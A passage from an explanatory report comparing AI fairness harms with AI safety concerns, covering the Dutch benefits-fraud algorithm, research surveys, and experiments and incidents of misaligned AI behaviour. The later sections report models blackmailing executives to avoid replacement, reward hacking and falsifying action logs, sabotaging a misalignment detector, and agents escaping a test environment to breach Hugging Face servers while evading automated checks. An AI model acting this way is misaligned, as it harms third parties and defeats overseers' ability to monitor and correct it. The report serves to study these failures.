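Even an unbiased and fairly accurate model would have flagged many honest parents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, and that a model flags 80% of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,600 fraudulent applicants and 4,900 honest parents, so about three-quarters of the people flagged would be honest. Equalising the false positive rate at 5% for every nationality would change which honest parents are flagged, but there would still be 4,900 of them. If a flag leads only to a fair check, each of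 them spends an afternoon looking for receipts, but if officials treat it as proof, each may have to repay years of allowance.

The table separates the parts of the harm that a better objective could have reduced from those that needed something else.

| Part of the harm | Would a better objective have helped? | What else could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Officials treated mistakes as fraud | Partly, if the model had predicted fraud instead of inaccuracy | A duty to prove intent |
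| People without Dutch citizenship got higher scores | Only if developers also removed nationality and inputs that reveal it | A legal ban; regular comparison of selection rates |
| Poorer families came under extra suspicion | Not if low income really did predict errors | Choosing whom to check at random instead of scoring people |
| Honest parents had to repay years of allowance | No | Proof before punishment; repayment in proportion to the mistake |
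| Parents struggled to clear their names | No | Reasons for each decision; an effective appeal |

In *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, Koning and Abdul-Aliyeva recommend a binding ban on using nationality, ethnicity and proxies for them in fraud risk scores, and an effective remedy for people whose rights authorities have violated. NL Times reported that in May 2026 a commission went further and urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination. Abandoning the model would have ended the unequal scoring, but not the harsh repayment rules, which did much of the damage. Giving the model a better objective would probably have prevented only the smaller part of the harm.

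Institutions also share the blame for failures that everyone regards as safety problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe looked for real examples of problems from the 2016 paper. In one, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian while she crossed away from a crosswalk. The operator who was supposed to be supervising the car was distracted by a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car did not distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over, but investigators found he had relied too much on the automation.

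Raji and Dobbe's medical example is closer to a case of a bad proxy. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. The project ended before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

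Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases to match existing categories, so their paper can't show how often institutions are to blame. But it does weaken the contrast between technical safety failures and institutional bias, as well as the claim that a misstated objective is what the two have in common. The clearest similarity between the Uber crash and the Dutch scandal is that in both, an organisation neglected its own safeguards.

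### Do the same methods work for both?

A biased classifier doesn't resist correction. The Dutch authority could have deleted its model at any time. Alignment researchers worry about agents that might hide their aims during a test or stop people from switching them off. Comparing scores between groups is a good way to find bias in a passive model, but it would not expose a system that behaves well only while people are watching.

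The two fields nevertheless work on some of the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that both study misspecification, distribution shift, unreliable benchmarks and ways of teaching a system what people value. They often approach these problems differently. For example, when the data change, safety researchers usually ask whether a system's performance gets worse, while ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair.

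Fixing one problem can also make the other worse, so it makes sense to test for both. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which toxicity filters, hate-speech detectors and alignment training harmed people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. If a filter blocks 95% of abusive messages but also many harmless ones written in that dialect, a company that measures only how much abuse gets through will consider it a success.

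Developers accept different duties for the two kinds of harm. Many have published frameworks listing the dangerous model abilities that would require them to add safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most set no threshold for discrimination. They name two exceptions, the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, classes decisions about eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so its duties would probably apply to a model like the Dutch one.

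### Is bias good practice for harder problems?

People who accept all these differences can still argue that bias is a warning about more capable AI. A risk score is one number with a known purpose, and officials can later compare it with what happened. If researchers can't specify a fair score, they should not expect to specify the goals of systems that choose among many actions in situations nobody foresaw. The safety researcher Stephen Casper similarly rejects the idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present-day systems.

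The comparison between COMPAS and catastrophic misalignment is imperfect because the two problems are hard for different reasons. COMPAS was hard because people wanted incompatible kinds of fairness. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not kill people, but it is difficult to ensure that a capable system has learned that goal and will keep to it. Equalising false positive rates gives researchers little practice at this.

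The argument is stronger when applied to organisations than to objectives. The Dutch authority had a simple model and could have compared its scores for different groups at any time. Yet the public did not learn about the model until 2019, six years after it came into use. An organisation that fails to notice or admit a fault in a simple model is unlikely to do better with one that nobody fully understands.

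### Would a shared label help or distract?

Both sides fear that the other's problems will crowd out their own. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that focusing on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. They also describe a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. Paul Christiano, who led the early work on learning from human preferences, worried that if companies used alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive, people who disliked the results might turn against alignment research in general. Casper quotes Christiano and shares his worry.

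Silva and Oduro's data partly test the fear that safety research is displacing ethics research. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Over that period, safety papers rose from 34 a year to 1,282, and ethics papers from 318 to 1,213. The conferences almost tripled in size, so the ethics share of all papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%, while the safety share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, the ethics share fell to 4.2%. These figures don't suggest that safety has driven out ethics research overall, but they don't measure whether it has taken funding or political attention, which is a large part of Silva and Oduro's complaint.

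### How far do the two communities work together?

Most papers in AI ethics and AI safety ignore the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. It rated 95.4% low on both. Of the rest, 72 combined ideas without much discussion of the other field, and 59 combined ideas and discussed the other field seriously. The remaining 32 were confrontational, and 26 of them came from AI ethics.

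A paper on a technical method for protecting privacy has little reason to discuss human extinction, so the 95.4% figure doesn't measure hostility. The scoring was also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, and their ratings at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their ratings.

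The finding that 83% of collaborations stay within one community makes the divide look starker than other co-authorship data does. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two communities. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53%, so the divide does not explain most of this dependence on a few people. Among authors with at least two papers in their data, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. Matching keywords takes little engagement with a field, but the result suggests that many researchers have at least some contact with both subjects.

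The papers differ more clearly in content. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this gap comes from their definitions, because they normally classified studies of social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of field, and found that only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

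The safety papers dealt with catastrophe almost as rarely as with race. Only 28 were mainly about deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or controlling untrustworthy systems. Almost three-quarters were about interpreting models' internal workings, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or alignment training. Some researchers do this work because they fear a catastrophe, but the work doesn't fit the common view that one field studies present harm and another studies future catastrophe.

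## What have experiments and incidents shown about misaligned behaviour?

The health-care algorithm only scored patients, but an agent can act on its own mistakes. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to reduce the number of patients who have waited more than 18 weeks. The agent might book extra clinics, but it could also cancel old referrals and write to tell those patients that their cases are closed. A wrong objective can lead an agent to take a series of unwanted actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

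Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent has a probability p of breaking a rule at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it breaks at least one rule in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, a chatbot that answers one question in a single step has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, while an agent that takes 100 independent steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once. Real steps aren't independent, since an agent that has found one shortcut will probably use it again, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

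### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned by the researchers' standard. Some recommended enslaving humanity, and others gave dangerous advice. The original model almost never answered like this. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

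In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for the flaws, explaining that they were for a computer security class. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. A plausible explanation is that the original examples fit an assistant that harms the people it works for, and that training strengthened this general pattern as well as the specific habit of writing flawed code.

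Many companies train models on programming tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment on the effects of such training. The researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments. It learned to cheat, and also began to lie about its goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Misbehaviour rose on all six of the study's measures at about the time the model began to cheat successfully.

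Models that learn to cheat in minor matters can also cheat more in serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a forum post about OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, reports that training on tasks where cheating did little harm raised successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28% before the training to 78% after it. All the tasks were invented and had a similar structure, so the cheating probably transferred more easily than it would in real work. The 28% rate before training is also worrying.

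### Blackmail in an invented office

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model manages email for an invented company and has a goal such as promoting American industry. The emails show that an executive is having an affair and will replace the model that afternoon with a system that has a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, the models didn't blackmail the executive.

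Critics call the scenario contrived, and they have a good case. One email gives the model a motive for blackmail, another gives it the means, and the researchers deliberately left it few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply be continuing a familiar plot. However, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious exercise, although a model's written reasoning is not a reliable measure of how it processes its situation. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use. The experiment shows that models from competing companies could behave this way, but it does not measure how often they would do so at work.

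Another objection is that prompts invite the behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a forum post about five older models, shows how much the wording matters. When told to perform at all costs, every model except Claude 3.5 cheated in some runs. Models were most likely to make no attempt to cheat when told not to, though the attempts that remained were more decisive. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. This makes the rate less general, but the problem remains because managers give their staff similar instructions, such as to hit a target whatever it takes.

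### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Other researchers avoid both objections by giving agents routine work and checking whether they take shortcuts. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company founded by AI safety researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, began publishing such tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios (Gray Swan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

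| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table. The cheating rates of two Google models differ almost eightfold, and some of the most capable models cheated least, so making models more capable doesn't inevitably make them cheat often.

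Even low rates matter for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so the rate should be very close to zero. With 50 opportunities a day, a rate of 4.1% would mean about two incidents a day, and a rate of 0.8% would mean about two in a five-day week.

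Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest, although it has published a policy on this. A model may also score low partly because it recognises that it is being tested, as models did in one of the hiring studies.

Government tests found cheating too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to cheat. All of them tried, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included concerns about prohibited actions that it then carried out. AISI used another language model to detect cheating and regards its figures as minimums because this monitor may miss cases.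 Automated detection can also produce false alarms. In a similar review, the US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts of a kind that occur in normal work, such as skipping a check. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of the cheating episodes included a written justification. Thaman suggests that models often treat the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. If so, many of these models were not hiding a plan, but their users still didn't get the work they asked for.

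### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

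The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of those later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

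The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from those 198.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that OpenAI's agents shared. Other agents found it and replied. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages on this improvised message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

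The agents soon worked out the correct flag for any task without doing the task. Submitting it would have earned full marks, but some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. The agents spent days looking for ways to get around this check by deception, including ways to falsify the records of their own actions, although OpenAI's version didn't include the check. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that METR and Redwood Research examined contained faked entries, all apparently small trials.

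The agents targeted Hugging Face to find information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working login details that people had left exposed online, and the next day agents gained control of some of the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research used AI software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at its peak. The software labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these labels closely.

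Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own research systems and took full control of one group of machines on 19 July. OpenAI's staff only discovered the agents that day, after an alert. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

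OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and the internet during training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software store, which erased an earlier message board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know the board existed, and testing resumed.

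### What caused it?

OpenAI names four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. It compares the reward hacking to that of its boat-racing agent.

Training probably strengthened these habits. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. OpenAI had trained some agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes that agents without permission to communicate picked up the habit from this training. METR and Redwood Research did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges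 independent root cause investigations* describes a stronger test METR wants, in which researchers would remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and check whether its behaviour changes.

The test conditions also mattered. Agents had no good way to give up on an impossible task, and some had the budget to continue for days. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later ran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. OpenAI says its existing system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests.

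These conditions limit what the incident shows about ordinary products. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly. But the incident is much less open to the objection raised against staged experiments, because nobody scripted the message board or gave the agents a reason to attack another company. Their instructions were to use only the specified weakness, and many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. One note ended "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

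One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". That description fits the agents' ability to coordinate and get past security, but there is less evidence that they wanted to escape human control. In the records that METR and Redwood Research studied, the agents' plans mostly concerned a test score, and they often discussed how to get past automated checks but rarely how to avoid detection by people.

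### Did the agents really "want" anything?

Reports of the incident describe the agents in terms of human motives, saying that they "volunteered" for risky experiments, pressured one another and made sacrifices for "the collective". Some agents did give up their own chance of a good score so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One objection to such language is that models learn to write from human text, so an agent that writes about helping its peers may be repeating a familiar phrase without any wish to help.

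The objection is reasonable, but it does not make the behaviour harmless. The evidence that the agents were misaligned is what they did to Hugging Face's servers, not what they wrote. We can predict that a chess program will take an undefended queen without deciding whether it wants to win. Similarly, an agent that writes that it needs information about the scorer, then searches a stranger's server for it, is following a goal in the sense that matters for security.

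The choice of words matters more when people look for a remedy. Someone who reads the messages as loyalty might conclude that the agents had formed a group with interests of its own. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents carried over a habit from training in teamwork, which suggests changing the training and keeping the agents apart. The investigators also had reason to distrust the more dramatic accounts, because they had too many records to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to summarise them. They found that it often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically, and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

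### Training that reduced misbehaviour

Training can also make models behave better, sometimes well beyond the cases it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents explaining how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

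Kutasov and colleagues had less success with a more obvious approach, training a model directly on cases that resembled the test. The model's score on that test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. A developer that had looked only at the test score would have thought the problem solved. The evidence for the broader training is also limited, since a score near zero on one set of invented dilemmas does not show how a newer model would behave over several days with an impossible task and hundreds of other agents.

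In Anthropic's experiment on cheating in programming tasks, training on human ratings also had mixed results. The model behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave when programming. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better. It still cheated, but this led to much less lying and sabotage, while strict warnings against cheating led to more. This resembles the control experiment with flawed code, where training on the same output was harmless if the user had requested it. In both cases, whether the act broke a rule seems to have affected what the model learned more than the act itself did. The Anthropic finding concerns instructions during training, so it doesn't mean that users should stop telling a finished model not to cheat.

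Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been expanding training that rewards agents for saying that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Its GPT-6.2 models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests four months later. The training may be part of the reason, but nobody has published a comparison with the same models trained without it. Anthropic's rate also fell, from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. These results are encouraging evidence that developers can reduce reward hacking.

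### What this means for hospitals, courts and firms

None of these studies observed an AI agent making real decisions about patients, defendants or job applicants, so their cheating rates can't be assumed to apply to such work. They also provide little evidence about tools like COMPAS, because a program that only calculates a risk score can't search for passwords or falsify its records, although it can be unfair.

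These findings matter when an organisation gives an agent a target and the power to change things. Hospitals often set tasks that turn out to be impossible, such as finding a bed on a full ward. A good agent would report that there is no bed, but one that behaved as agents did in ExploitGym might mark an occupied bed as free. The computer system would accept the entry, and a patient would be left in a corridor.

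Skipped checks could be harder to notice. Suppose a court uses an agent to summarise defendants' criminal records and tells it to compare every entry with the original file. If the agent compares only half of them and reports that it has finished, most of its summaries will still be correct, and they will look the same as fully checked ones. The court would have to check a sample against the files to find out.

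A firm choosing an agent can use cheating rates as one piece of evidence, but a model that rarely cheats may still be unfair, bad at the job, or unsafe in other ways. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models, which cheated more often than OpenAI's, were among the best at resisting harmful instructions hidden in documents. An employer whose agent reads CVs might care more about this resistance than about cheating, since an applicant could hide a line telling the agent to rank them first.

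Working out afterwards what an agent did can also be expensive. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the records, and they still expect their report to contain errors they missed. A hospital investigating why its agent had cancelled a referral would have a much smaller problem, but also far less money and expertise. Requiring a person's approval before the agent can cancel anything would be safer.

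## How has researchers' concern changed in repeated surveys?

Most of the experiments on misaligned agents date from 2025 and 2026. The longest-running survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016 and last collected answers in December 2024, shows that concern was already growing by some measures. But the clearest growth came before the summer of 2022, and on several questions opinion has hardly changed.

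### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the survey. It invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, few of whom specialise in safety. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions have stayed the same since 2016.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the original round, in which 352 of 1,634 invited authors replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 round only in September 2026, in a short notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. An article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives more detail. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received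 2,052 replies. It removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where those invited had published | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | The same six as in 2023 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Share wanting society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |

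The change from two venues to six in 2023 probably had little effect on the results. In that round, 58% of respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions were very similar to those of the other respondents.

### Support for more safety research

The last row of the table comes from a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. AI Impacts defines AI safety research as research that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable.

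AI Impacts gives each person only some of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. This one was answered by 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022, so the margins of error are about 8 and 6 percentage points. A rise of 19 points is still much too large to be chance. The later increases, from 68% to 70% and then to 72%, are so small that opinion may not have changed.

ChatGPT can't explain the large rise, because OpenAI released it in November 2022, after that year's survey had closed on 3 August. The rise may even have been over by 2019, when Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. But they described safety more broadly than AI Impacts did, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend.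 Hardly anyone in machine learning would object to that, so the 68% may overstate how far opinion had shifted under AI Impacts' definition.

Opinions can also change while answers to this question stay the same, because people compare the amount of safety research they want with the current amount, which has grown. Someone who thought 2% was about right would have gone from answering "more" to "less" as safety's share of papers at three leading conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024. The share answering "more" did not fall, so either many researchers now want more safety research than they used to, or they haven't noticed how much it has grown.

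Many people count bias as a safety problem, so some of this support might be for work on fairness. AI Impacts partly tested this in 2023. Everyone who got the question saw four examples of safety research, and a random half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI systems. The extra example made no detectable difference to the answers. With roughly 660 people in each half, the test could have missed an effect of up to about five points, but it rules out a large one. It can't show what people had in mind, and some may have been thinking of bias even without the example.

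### An important problem, but not a more urgent one

Another set of questions relates more closely to misalignment. Respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's 2014 argument about machines with the wrong goal, then rated the importance and difficulty of the problem it describes. In 2023, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. 57% rated it harder or much harder than other problems in AI.

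Yet respondents did not generally think that working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. These answers are compatible, because a researcher might expect the kind of machines Russell describes to be decades away and think that useful work on them has to wait, or might consider the problem so hard that effort is better spent elsewhere. The 54% is incomplete evidence of alarm without this answer.

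Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important, urgent and difficult than respondents did in 2016. Support for prioritising safety research also grew between 2016 and 2022.

### The odds of an extremely bad outcome

AI Impacts also asks respondents to assign probabilities to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to assume that it will exist at some point, and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

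The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. A few very high answers can raise the mean without affecting the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. For example, if five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 52%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. If the most worried researcher changes 52% to 27%, the mean drops to 9% and the median stays at 5%.

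The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance also dropped, from 48% to 38%, so the fall wasn't due only to a few extreme answers. Researchers' estimates on this question went down in the year when ChatGPT became famous and hundreds of prominent people signed warnings about AI.

The median probability that respondents gave to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

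In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%. Medians of 5%, 2%, 5% and 5% show no trend, and the 2% is a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys.

### Did the risk of extinction double?

In a separate question, respondents estimated how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They did not have to assume that HLMI will exist, or to divide 100% among several outcomes. In 2023, the median answer among 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

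The median doubled within 14 months, but the mean rose by only two percentage points. A median can double without a large shift in opinion because most people answer such questions in round numbers. Suppose 53 of 100 researchers say 5% and 47 say 10%, so the median is 5%. If four switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, but the mean rises only from 7.35% to 7.55%.

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Across all three versions, about 47% of respondents in 2023 put the chance at 10% or more. Portfolio reports that 51% did in 2024. The median probably moved because this share rose above half. The rise of four or five points is slightly larger than chance would easily produce, but it is modest.

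Such a jump can mean little, because two versions of the question in the 2023 round had medians as far apart as the change over the next 14 months. The general version covers every way AI might cause extinction or disempowerment. A narrower version, the closest of the three to misalignment, covers only cases where humans can't control advanced AI systems. Those cases can't be more likely than AI catastrophes in general, but the median was 10% for the narrower version and 5% for the general one. Different groups answered the two versions, and the share giving at least 10% was 51% for the narrower version and 47% for the general one, a difference that could easily be chance.

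News reports often simplify the question as well as the number. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their power over events, so it is impossible to tell from the answers how much of the 10% is for extinction alone.

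### Where opinion stayed the same

Other answers show little growth in alarm between 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The share choosing a slower pace was 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024. Support for "much slower" grew from 5% to 9%, however, so some of those who wanted to slow down now wanted it more strongly.

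AI Impacts also lists 11 possible developments over the next 30 years and asks how much concern each deserves. The share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern fell from 86% to 83% for false information such as deepfakes, and from 79% to 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For the two scenarios in which powerful AI systems have the wrong goals, the shares in 2024 were 46% and 43%.

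In 2022, 59% of surveyed researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research to a large extent or almost entirely. In 2023, 55% said so. Since 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted more safety research, a good number of them must think both that the risks deserve more work and that much of the public fear is misinformed.

### Another survey, another question

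In 2022, Michael and colleagues put a different kind of question to researchers who publish on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

In AI Impacts' 2023 round, by contrast, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% may well not call it "plausible", and the linguistics question covers only this century and decisions made by AI systems. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the linguistics survey's target group took part, about 5%. A single survey also can't show whether the 36% would have been higher or lower a few years earlier.

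### The people who did not reply

Nine out of ten people AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2024 did not take part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the previous round, argued in a comment that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

People who choose to take part in a survey can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put nearly the same extinction question to the audience of a Harvard University event about the risk. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of AI Impacts' respondents. The wording differed slightly and the audience answered more than two years later, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend an event about AI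 catastrophe tend to be worried about it.

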